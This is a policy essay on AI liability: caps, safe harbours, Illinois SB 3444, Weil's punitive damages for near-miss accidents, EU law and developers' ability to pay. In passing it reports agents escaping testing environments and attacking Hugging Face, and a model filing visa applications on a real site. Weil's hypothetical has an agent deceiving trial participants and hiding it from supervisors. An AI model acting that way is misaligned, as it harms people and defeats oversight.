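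Suppose the department requires the seller of an airport scanner to carry $100 million of insurance. If terrorists smuggle a bomb past the scanner and cause $3 billion of harm, the seller owes at most $100 million. The department can't require so much insurance that buying it would unreasonably distort the product's price, so the cap can be far below the harm. The Act's higher level of approval, called certification, also gives the seller a defence that can remove its liability completely, unless the seller misled the department.

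The SAFETY Act shows that a government can examine a product before protecting its maker. It is a less convincing guide to what AI developers should owe, because an AI model might help an attacker do something they couldn't have done alone, whereas a security scanner that fails doesn't make terrorists more capable.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in the US Senate in June 2025. It deals with AI mistakes that reach the public through professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would have to publish how it tested its model, where the model performs badly, and the specification for how it should behave. In return, if a doctor relied on the model's wrong diagnosis, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had been reckless or dishonest. This makes some sense when a trained person can check the model's work, but in most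 catastrophes there would be no such person between the model and the victims.

California's SB 813, a bill by the state senator Jerry McNerney, was closer to Ball's plan. In an early version from 2025, the state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promoted the bill.

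### What Illinois's SB 3444 would protect

The most far-reaching proposal is Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would exempt developers from liability for "critical harms" if they met the bill's conditions. The bill covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million of computing.

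A critical harm has to be large, and it also has to happen in a particular way. The model must have caused or materially enabled the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. This must have happened through one of two routes:

- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- the model acted with no meaningful human intervention, and its conduct would have been a crime if a human had done the same thing with intent, recklessness or negligence.

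If an agent breaks into a power company's network on its own and causes $2 billion of damage, that would probably be a critical harm. A bank's $2 billion loss from following a model's bad investment advice would not be one, and ordinary liability rules would apply.

The developer loses the exemption if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. If a developer's engineers warned that a model could help people make a nerve agent, and its managers released the model unchanged, the developer might well be reckless. If a developer failed to run a test that any careful competitor would have run, it was probably only negligent, so it would keep the exemption.

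The developer must also publish a safety and security protocol and, when it releases the model, a transparency report. The protocol summarises how the developer tests for critical harms, what results would count as a critical risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The report summarises the test results and how the developer responded to them. The developer may redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

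The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor for critical harm after release, but the exemption doesn't clearly depend on whether the developer does so. The developer can skip both documents for a new model if it doesn't reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way.

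A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the European Union's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. Or it could sign an agreement that lets a US federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about the ones it has released. The bill doesn't require the models to pass those evaluations. Complying with a substantially similar framework in another state would also count, and the bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

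### An exemption that begins at $1 billion

SB 3444 removes liability completely once the harm is large enough, whereas a liability cap sets a maximum payment. Under the bill, a compliant but careless developer could owe $900 million for a $900 million loss and nothing for a $1.1 billion one.

The table compares this with a $1 billion cap and with Ball's option of protecting developers only from smaller claims. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to make a chemical weapon and contaminates a port, causing fewer than 100 deaths and serious injuries. The developer has met the conditions of each scheme but has been negligent, and it can afford to pay any award. We assume that protection under Ball's option ends completely at $500 million.

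| Property damage | Developer pays with no protection | With a $1 billion cap | Under SB 3444 | With protection only below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $400 million | $0 |
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $1.1 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | $0 | $50 billion |

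Ball's option spares developers many smaller lawsuits but leaves them fully liable for the worst harms, which is almost the reverse of SB 3444.

SB 3444 can also make it costly for a developer to limit an accident. In the earlier example, an escaped agent has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm, and a shutdown system (measure D) would reduce the harm to $10 billion. A compliant, non-reckless developer would owe nothing with or without D. Now suppose a better system could limit the harm to $800 million and fewer than 100 serious injuries, which would cut society's expected loss by $246 million a year. If victims could show negligence, the developer would now owe $800 million after an accident instead of nothing. This would add $4 million a year to its expected damages and leave it slightly worse off financially, even if the system cost nothing to install. With a $1 billion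 cap instead, the same system would save it $1 million a year.

A developer would still have other reasons to stop an accident, such as keeping its customers. If it deliberately let the damage grow past $1 billion to escape liability, it would lose the exemption because the harm was intentional. It is less clear that a court would call it reckless for failing to buy a better shutdown system years earlier.

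The threshold would also create strange lawsuits. After an accident that cost about $1 billion, the victims would want to show that the total damage was smaller, and the developer that it was larger. The bill appoints nobody to work out the total. Ball recognises this problem with the $500 million option and suggests that the law name a neutral party to estimate the damage before any lawsuit.

A supporter could defend the threshold by arguing that only very large claims threaten a developer's survival. But a cap would address that concern without liability suddenly dropping from $1 billion to nothing, and victims would still have something to share.

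### Whether a published plan is the same as taking care

The main objection to SB 3444 is that a developer can publish a protocol without being careful. The protocol has to cover certain topics, but the bill doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them. For example, the protocol must explain "whether and how" the developer will use outside experts to assess its models, so a developer could comply by stating that it won't use any. It could also set its own risk thresholds too high and then follow them. Nobody outside the company would have to check the documents before it gained the exemption.

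Publishing a protocol still has some value because researchers and customers can criticise a weak one. A developer also loses the exemption if it ignores its own protocol before release, but this gives it a reason to promise less, since a modest protocol is easier to follow.

Supporters of earned protection can reply that audits would make the conditions much more demanding. Under Ball's plan, the private body writes the standard and checks each year that the developer meets it. If the standard required both containment and a shutdown system, a developer would have to buy both to get the protection, while a firm with a $1 billion cap and no such conditions would buy neither. A well-designed safe harbour could therefore lead to more safety spending than a low cap.

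However, the audits are only as good as the bodies that carry them out. Developers would choose their own certifier, and Ball expects certifiers to compete partly on cost. The threat that every developer a certifier had approved would lose protection if its licence were revoked might deter them from choosing a lax one, but Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. If one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence because careful developers would be punished too. A statute would also have to settle whether revocation after a disaster let the victims of that disaster sue, or only people harmed later.

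Even honest auditors can only check for the precautions in the standard. As under a negligence rule, a developer with full protection from lawsuits would not need to take any other precautions to avoid paying damages.

A rebuttable presumption would partly solve this problem. Suppose a certified developer worth $30 billion has no shutdown system, and victims of a catastrophe might persuade a court that a careful developer would have had one. If the victims were certain to win, a 0.5% annual chance of catastrophe would cost the developer an expected $150 million a year. A shutdown system costs $15 million a year, so it is worth buying if the victims have more than a 10% chance of winning. The presumption therefore seems better for the public than full protection, provided enough developers still join.

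### Illinois passes audits without the exemption

OpenAI supported Illinois bill SB 3444 in April 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this as a notable shift, because the company had previously focused mostly on opposing restrictive bills. Anthropic opposed SB 3444, and in May OpenAI disavowed the bill's safe harbour.

SB 3444 did not get out of committee. The Illinois Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action in mid-July. Legislators could revive the bill before their two-year session ends in January 2027, but this looks unlikely.

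Illinois lawmakers passed a different bill, SB 315, without the safe harbour. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies would have to assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks increasing transparency*. They would also need a yearly outside audit, which McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* calls the first requirement of its kind. Advocates had wanted audits in similar laws in California and New York but failed to get them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

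Most of SB 315 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits are due to begin in 2028. State officials would enforce its rules, and victims couldn't sue a developer just for breaking them. Victims would keep their ordinary claims for negligence, though, and an audit that revealed a neglected risk might help them.

SB 315 weakens the argument that legislators have to offer protection to get developers to accept audits, because legislators can simply require audits. Ball answers that governments are too slow to write good rules for a technology that changes this quickly, and that competing private bodies would find better ones. That may be true, and it supports letting private bodies write the rules, but it doesn't explain why developers that follow those rules should also be free from lawsuits.

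### Protection for developers that report incidents

The federal government has considered a narrower kind of protection, for companies that report safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies later disclosed more escapes, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Legal duties to report did not always help. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

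The White House began by threatening AI developers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That month, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration as embracing legal liability to enforce AI safety.

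A month later the task force seemed to change its approach. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that at a closed meeting on 12 November, task force officials recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure. A Chinese account, *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (金融界, 2026), adds that officials thought the existing standards for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing information. The account says they also urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

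These details come from an anonymous official. The administration's public statement, as The Express Tribune reports it, is narrower. It refers to helping providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. It mentions AI developers separately, in connection with national standards for reporting incidents, so it is unclear whether developers would get the same protection as the companies their models might attack.

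In either case, the recommendation concerns penalties from regulators, not claims by victims. Suppose an AI agent causes $200 million of damage to a bank's systems, and a federal agency waives a $10 million fine because the developer reported the incident promptly. The bank could still sue the developer for the $200 million, so the developer would keep most of its financial incentive to prevent the accident, unlike a developer with an exemption under SB 3444.

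The developer would also still have a reason to hide the accident, because the bank's lawyers might use the report as evidence. Legislators could bar that use while leaving the bank free to prove its case in other ways. American law already treats the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes this way. Such a rule would make it safer for developers to report incidents, and it would not limit the damages a court could award.

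## The case against any cap

Trout and Ball would each relieve developers of some liability for a catastrophe in return for measures such as insurance or audits. Opponents of caps think that a developer that keeps the profits from a dangerous system should pay for all the harm the system causes. The biggest difficulty for this view is that no company could pay for the largest catastrophes. To get around this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed that after much smaller accidents, courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe.

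### Why the developer should bear the whole cost

A developer and its customers receive most of the benefit of a more capable model, while strangers bear much of the risk. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedy is to make whoever creates it pay. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that lawsuits are the best way to do this for AI.

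Weil compares AI with climate change, where a tax works better than liability. A government can tax carbon dioxide by the tonne because every tonne does about the same damage, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular driver. With AI, regulators can't measure a model's danger well enough to tax it before release. But if an agent disables a power grid, investigators can probably work out whose agent it was.

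Weil and Arnold (2025) give two further reasons in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to a group advising California on AI policy. The Institute for Law & AI published the comments as Weil and Arnold's personal views. They argue that liability rises automatically with the harm, so a company has more to lose from a more dangerous product. Liability also lets the company choose its own safeguards, which helps when nobody has yet established which work best.

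In the earlier example, a shutdown system reduces the harm from an escaped agent from $50 billion to $10 billion. Suppose the developer's engineers find a way to reduce it to $5 billion. With a 0.5% yearly chance of an escape, this would save a developer worth $30 billion an expected $25 million a year under full strict liability, but nothing under a $1 billion cap. Under full liability, the developer might well pay for the improvement before any regulator had heard of the idea.

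Weil wants strict liability because courts ask only narrow questions when deciding whether someone was negligent. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk of driving such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a developer had run the usual tests, not whether it should have waited six months for better ones.

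Weil rejects the Price-Anderson Act as a model for AI. A cap leaves a nuclear operator with little reason to prevent some risks, but regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so their rules can reduce those risks. Nobody can yet write rules that would make the most capable AI systems safe, so Weil thinks a nuclear-style cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

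Trout would reply that a high cap with compulsory insurance can make a developer more careful than it would be with no insurance. Weil also supports compulsory insurance, so they disagree mainly about who should pay for losses above the cap. Weil would keep the developer's own money at risk for those losses. Weil and Arnold also warn that insurers stop tracking a risk when the law removes the liability for it. If a cap limits a developer's liability to $1 billion, its insurer has no reason to ask whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $50 billion.

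### Charging for a catastrophe that nearly happened

Removing a cap does little to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer many times over, and nobody could sue after human extinction. In 2024 Anthropic, which later opposed SB 3444, told California lawmakers that it would rather hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes than have officials enforce safety rules in advance. Weil criticises that position in *Your AI Breaks It?* because of these limits on liability.

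*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* sets out Weil's alternative, which relies on punitive damages. Courts award these on top of compensation for the victim's losses, usually to punish very bad conduct. Weil would use them to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when the actual harm was smaller.

Weil imagines a company that asks an AI agent to run a trial of a dangerous new drug. The agent struggles to recruit participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. Some become seriously ill and sue. The agent has shown that it will deceive people to reach its goal, and a similar agent with a more ambitious goal might have waited until it could do far more damage. Weil calls this a "warning shot", and we can call it a warning accident.

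Suppose the participants suffer $10 million of harm, and the evidence shows that releasing this agent also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, after which nobody could have collected damages. The expected uncompensated harm was therefore $100 million, so the court might add that amount to the $10 million in damages.

That would be enough only if every such release led to a trial. Often the agent might never face a situation that reveals the problem, or its victims might never learn that it deceived them. If only one release in 20 led to a trial, a developer facing a $100 million award would expect to pay $5 million per release. The award would have to be 20 times as large, or $2 billion, to make the expected payment equal the expected harm.

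The table shows how the award depends on how often such conduct leads to a case courts can try. It excludes the ordinary damages of $10 million.

| Chance that a release leads to a trial | Trials per catastrophe | Award needed | Expected payment by a developer worth $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 5% | 500 | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 0.5% | 50 | $20 billion | $100 million |
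| 0.1% | 10 | $100 billion | $30 million |
| 0.01% | 1 | $1 trillion | $3 million |

Weil's own example has a higher risk, a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for their injuries. This simplified example doesn't adjust for similar releases that never reach court.

### If there are few warning accidents

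Trout has three objections to Weil's proposal: there may be few warning accidents, juries' estimates would be noisy, and such large awards may conflict with the constitutional right to due process.

As the table shows, the number of warning accidents matters. With fewer than about 33 trials per catastrophe, the award has to exceed $30 billion, which this developer can't pay. Weil accepts this limit. With 1,000 warning accidents per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with ten they are unlikely to make developers guard against the most extreme risks. Weil told Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that liability policies currently reach about $10 billion. If developers had no money beyond their insurance, the method could therefore cover a $10 trillion catastrophe with 1,000 warning accidents and a $100 billion one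 with ten.

Human extinction is much harder to cover. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, even without counting future generations. A one in a million chance of extinction is then an expected loss of $80 billion. A developer worth $30 billion couldn't pay that. It would still lose everything in a trial, which would be a strong deterrent if trials were likely. But if 5% of releases led to one, it would expect to lose only $1.5 billion per release, which it might accept for a good chance of a much larger profit.

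Weil points out that the proposal can work without any warning accidents happening, because developers who expect to pay for them may take enough care to avoid them. But Weil accepts that it would work badly if developers thought such accidents were rare. If there is good evidence that they will be rare, Weil would consider requiring a regulator's approval before models are released, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

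### Whether developers would prevent only the warning accidents

A developer could also try to make warning accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose it has a 5% chance of causing the drug-trial accident, and a $2 million filter that blocks the most obvious kinds of deception would cut this to 0.5%. If the punitive award were always $2 billion, the filter would reduce the developer's expected punitive damages by $90 million. But it would do nothing about an agent that hides its intentions until it can cause a catastrophe.

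Commenters raised this problem in response to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and Weil agreed that it was a real danger. Weil's reply was that the award should depend heavily on whether the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* turns this into a formula:

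*punitive award = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)*

*N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the victims' ordinary damages, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total ordinary damages that the developer should have expected when it released the system. In the example, *N* is $100 million and *C<sub>P</sub>* is $10 million. Without the filter, a 5% chance of the accident makes *C<sub>T</sub>* $500,000. If this is the only kind of accident, the last fraction equals 1 and the award is $2 billion.

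With the filter, *C<sub>T</sub>* falls to $50,000 and the award rises to $20 billion. The developer still expects to pay $100 million in punitive damages, so the filter saves it only $450,000 in ordinary damages and isn't worth buying. A measure that halved the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe would reduce the expected punitive payment to $50 million.

The last fraction matters when a system could cause several kinds of accident. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how closely the victims' kind of accident is connected to the catastrophe, and *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average for all kinds. If precautions that halve the victims' expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Suppose the drug-trial agent deceives some patients and gives others the wrong dose because of typing errors, and both kinds of accident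 cause equal expected harm. If *E<sub>P</sub>* is 1 for deception and 0.2 for typing errors, the average is 0.6, so deception would account for about $83 million of the $100 million in expected punitive damages and typing errors for about $17 million.

This is a good answer in theory, but the court has to notice that the filter has made accidents rarer. It also fails if the developer is good enough at preventing accidents. If the filter reduced the chance of an accident to 0.05%, the award should be $200 billion. A developer worth $30 billion would then expect to pay only $15 million, so the filter would save it $85 million without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

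### What juries and courts would have to do

The formula depends on numbers that experts disagree about. If one jury put the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, they would calculate expected harms of $100 million and $1 million for the same conduct.

Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and that regulators have to make theirs before anything has gone wrong. A jury can examine how a particular system failed and hear from both sides' experts. It has to decide how dangerous the release should have looked to the developer at the time, without predicting the future of AI. Weil also told Filan that juries can make large errors without distorting incentives, as long as the errors aren't systematically in one direction.

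That works for awards the developer can afford, but not for larger ones. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, half of juries choose $2 billion, and the other half choose $38 billion. The average award is right, but bankruptcy reduces only the awards that are too high, so a developer worth $30 billion would pay either $2 billion or $30 billion, an average of $16 billion.

A fixed formula would reduce disagreement between juries. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested basing punitive damages on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, with the award increasing for each one that applied. Weil finds that formula too arbitrary but would welcome a better one that legislators could write into a statute.

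The legal barriers are probably higher. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and victims could rarely prove either against a developer that had followed normal industry practice. The Supreme Court also wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. The $2 billion award in the example is 200 times the ordinary damages. If courts allowed only nine times, the award would be $90 million, and a developer with a 5% chance of going to trial would expect to pay $4.5 million instead of $100 million.

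Weil doesn't expect courts to change these rules on their own. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a well-known case for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, but courts haven't adopted it. Legislators could remove the recklessness requirement, and Weil suggests that a clear statute might also satisfy the Supreme Court, because developers would know in advance what they might owe. This is plausible because fair notice is one of the Court's concerns, but no court has approved such a scheme for AI.

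### American proposals to extend liability

According to Eastland, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new safety rules. But there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, or on how careful its developer has to be. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, responds by proposing three changes that would make American law more demanding.

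California has made a small change of this kind. Under a law signed in October 2025, companies that develop, modify or use AI can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the statute doesn't create strict liability and that defendants keep their other defences.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026, goes much further. It makes frontier developers strictly liable for any of four kinds of catastrophic harm:

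- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

The bill puts no limit on the damages victims can recover. It caps the civil penalties a state's attorney general can seek at $5 million per violation, but removes that cap if the harm involves critical infrastructure.

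A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its descendants. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose one company releases an open model, a second modifies it, and the modified version causes $20 billion of damage. If the second company is worth $1 billion, the first might have to pay almost all of the damages.

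The bill exempts businesses that only use a frontier model, although they could still be liable under other laws. It also exempts lenders and passive investors, which gives them less reason to press for safety.

Its $1 billion threshold would give a careful developer a strong reason to keep property damage below that amount, whereas the threshold in SB 3444 could give a compliant developer a financial reason to let the damage exceed it. The careful developer might owe nothing for $900 million of damage under ordinary negligence law but would owe the full amount for $1.1 billion.

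The model bill does not solve the problem that led Weil to propose punitive damages. It doesn't require developers to buy insurance, and a $10 million drug-trial accident would be too small to fall under its strict liability rule. Making several developers jointly liable would help if one of them was rich, but Weil estimates that this would increase the largest collectable award less than tenfold.

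The Future of Life Institute (2026) has also drafted a product liability bill that could cover smaller accidents. The bill treats the developer as the model's manufacturer and voids business-to-business contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to someone else. Weil and Arnold would give businesses more freedom to divide liability by contract, because businesses can negotiate over the price of the risk. They make an exception for harm to outsiders, who could not negotiate.

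In Congress, Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill concerns harm that developers' agents cause and, Wu reports, would make it easier for third parties to sue. Its terms could change, because a discussion draft invites comments before a bill is formally introduced. On the same day, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

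Some Republicans also want more liability. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). An earlier bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would let people sue developers in federal court and has a separate part on unfair contract terms that limit liability.

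### Europe moves away from ceilings

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems, with low caps. An operator would have paid at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for property damage and certain economic losses.

These limits applied to the total paid to everyone harmed in the same incident. If a surgical robot had injured three patients in one incident, causing each €1.5 million of harm, they would have shared €2 million, or about €667,000 each. An incident that killed 1,000 people would have cost the operator no more under this scheme than one that killed two, although victims could still have brought separate claims under product liability law.

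The Commission never proposed these caps. In 2022 it proposed a different, fault-based directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive no longer lets countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect. The 1985 law it replaces allowed caps of 70 million ecus (the currency unit that preceded the euro) or more, and Germany, for example, set its cap at €85 million. The new directive explicitly covers software, including AI. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*. The 1985 law still governs earlier products.

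However, the new directive doesn't make developers pay for every kind of harm. Victims must prove that the product was defective, though the directive makes this easier in complicated cases. Developers can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This defence could be important for AI systems that fail in unexpected ways.

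Only individuals can claim under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. If an AI agent shut down a European power grid, injured people could use the directive to recover their full losses, but factories couldn't use it to claim for lost production. Europe has therefore removed the cap on some claims without making developers pay the whole cost of a catastrophe.

### Whether full liability would stop useful AI

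Critics worry that unlimited liability would discourage developers from building systems that would do much more good than harm. Weil replies that a developer can include its expected damages in the price. If an agent earns $200 million a year, and safety measures and expected damages together cost $60 million, the developer still makes $140 million. Under full liability, it would withdraw only agents that earn less than their own safety measures and expected damages cost.

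This reasoning fails when the public receives benefits that the developer can't charge for. The agent described earlier earned its developer $50 million and cost it $60 million, but brought the public another $300 million.

Weil proposes rewarding the benefits directly, through grants, prizes or tax credits. For that agent, a subsidy of $15 million a year would be enough, whereas a $1 billion cap would leave other people with $245 million of expected harm a year. But governments would have to identify which products deserve a subsidy. Weil would also subsidise safety research, because competitors can copy a developer's discoveries, and even full liability won't reward the developer for the accidents those competitors avoid.

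Courts also make mistakes. If a model advises a million patients, many will get worse even if its advice is excellent, and some may win lawsuits they should have lost. Weil and Arnold accept that limiting liability may be justified in fields like healthcare, where injuries are common even with good care. They think excessive litigation is less of a concern for extreme accidents, which are rare and easy to recognise. On this view, protection from liability makes more sense for ordinary claims than for catastrophes, but a cap limits liability only for the largest losses.

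In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) asks who can reduce and insure the risk that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. Logue would not impose strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, on the providers of AI financial advisers, because a market crash would hurt their customers all at once and nobody could insure against it. A frontier developer has more control over whether its agent escapes than a financial adviser has over a crash, which favours strict liability. But insurers can't cover the largest AI catastrophes either, so this test only partly supports Weil's position.

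Compulsory insurance may be a greater threat to useful AI than the absence of a cap. Under Weil's plan, the required cover would rise with the model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that couldn't buy it or raise enough capital to insure itself couldn't release the model. Suppose a regulator decided that a model had a one in a million chance of causing $50 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $50,000. If insurers offered no more than $10 billion of cover, a developer worth $30 billion still couldn't release it. Requiring only partial insurance, as in the earlier example, would avoid this.

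Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) notes that they would still be liable for harm in countries with strict rules, but victims might be unable to collect from a company with few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts the United States and China would agree to one.

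## Whether a legal cap matters when firms could not pay more anyway

Trout argues that a high liability cap need not weaken a developer's incentives, because insolvency already limits what the developer can pay. This argument holds only if the cap is higher than the amount the developer could pay, and that amount has changed very quickly. A $1 billion cap would make no difference to a start-up worth $50 million, but after a $50 billion catastrophe it would save the richest developers $49 billion.

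### What the largest developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout asked whether each developer could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, and neither could Anthropic, which investors then valued at about $60 billion, unless it raised more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which was valued at $300 billion but was losing billions of dollars a year.

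The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are now badly out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026). Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the sale, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

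Anthropic could therefore probably pay the full cost of a $50 billion catastrophe in cash. A rich developer without the cash could sell new shares, even if the catastrophe had destroyed most of its value. For example, a developer whose business fell in value from $1.5 trillion to $150 billion, before counting any damages, could raise $50 billion by selling new investors a third of the company. With a $1 billion cap, it would need to sell less than 1%.

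A company's valuation still overstates what victims could collect if it failed. Trout points out that much of a start-up's value lies in its software, brand and employees' knowledge. These are hard to sell in bankruptcy, and California law lets employees leave for a competitor. Victims might also have to share the remaining money with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at about $800 billion, and suppliers could claim damages if a bankrupt developer broke such contracts.

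Suppose a developer has $131 billion in cash and no other assets. Courts have awarded victims $300 billion, and the developer owes suppliers $100 billion for broken contracts. If all claims rank equally, each creditor receives about 33 cents on the dollar, and the victims get $98 billion. That is far less than their losses, but 98 times what they would receive under a $1 billion cap.

### Anthropic's settlement and Character.AI's bankruptcy

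Anthropic has already paid more than $1 billion to settle a lawsuit. In September 2025 it agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*, 2025). Its insurance did not cover the full cost (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). The settlement was about 1% of the money Anthropic held a year later. A cap on damages for catastrophes would not have applied to this copyright case, but the settlement shows that the company could pay more than $1 billion.

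Character.AI, which runs chatbots that act as companions or fictional characters, is at the other extreme. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used its chatbots, and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December it said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

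Suppose the victims and other creditors of such a company were owed $640 million and could share the whole $32 million. They would receive 5 cents on the dollar, so a family that had won $10 million in court would get $500,000, plus anything the company's insurers paid. The family would get the same amount with or without a $1 billion cap.

Trout expected start-ups to end up "very judgment-proof or not at all", and these two companies fit that prediction. Anthropic's valuation rose about 25-fold between Trout's figures and the company's sale of shares. So if legislators set a cap to match what a young company can pay, the company might be able to pay many times more two years later.

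| Company | Evidence of its wealth | Could it pay $1 billion? | Could it pay $50 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net assets in the hundreds of billions (mid-2025) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand before its share sale; valued at $1.5 trillion | Yes | Probably |
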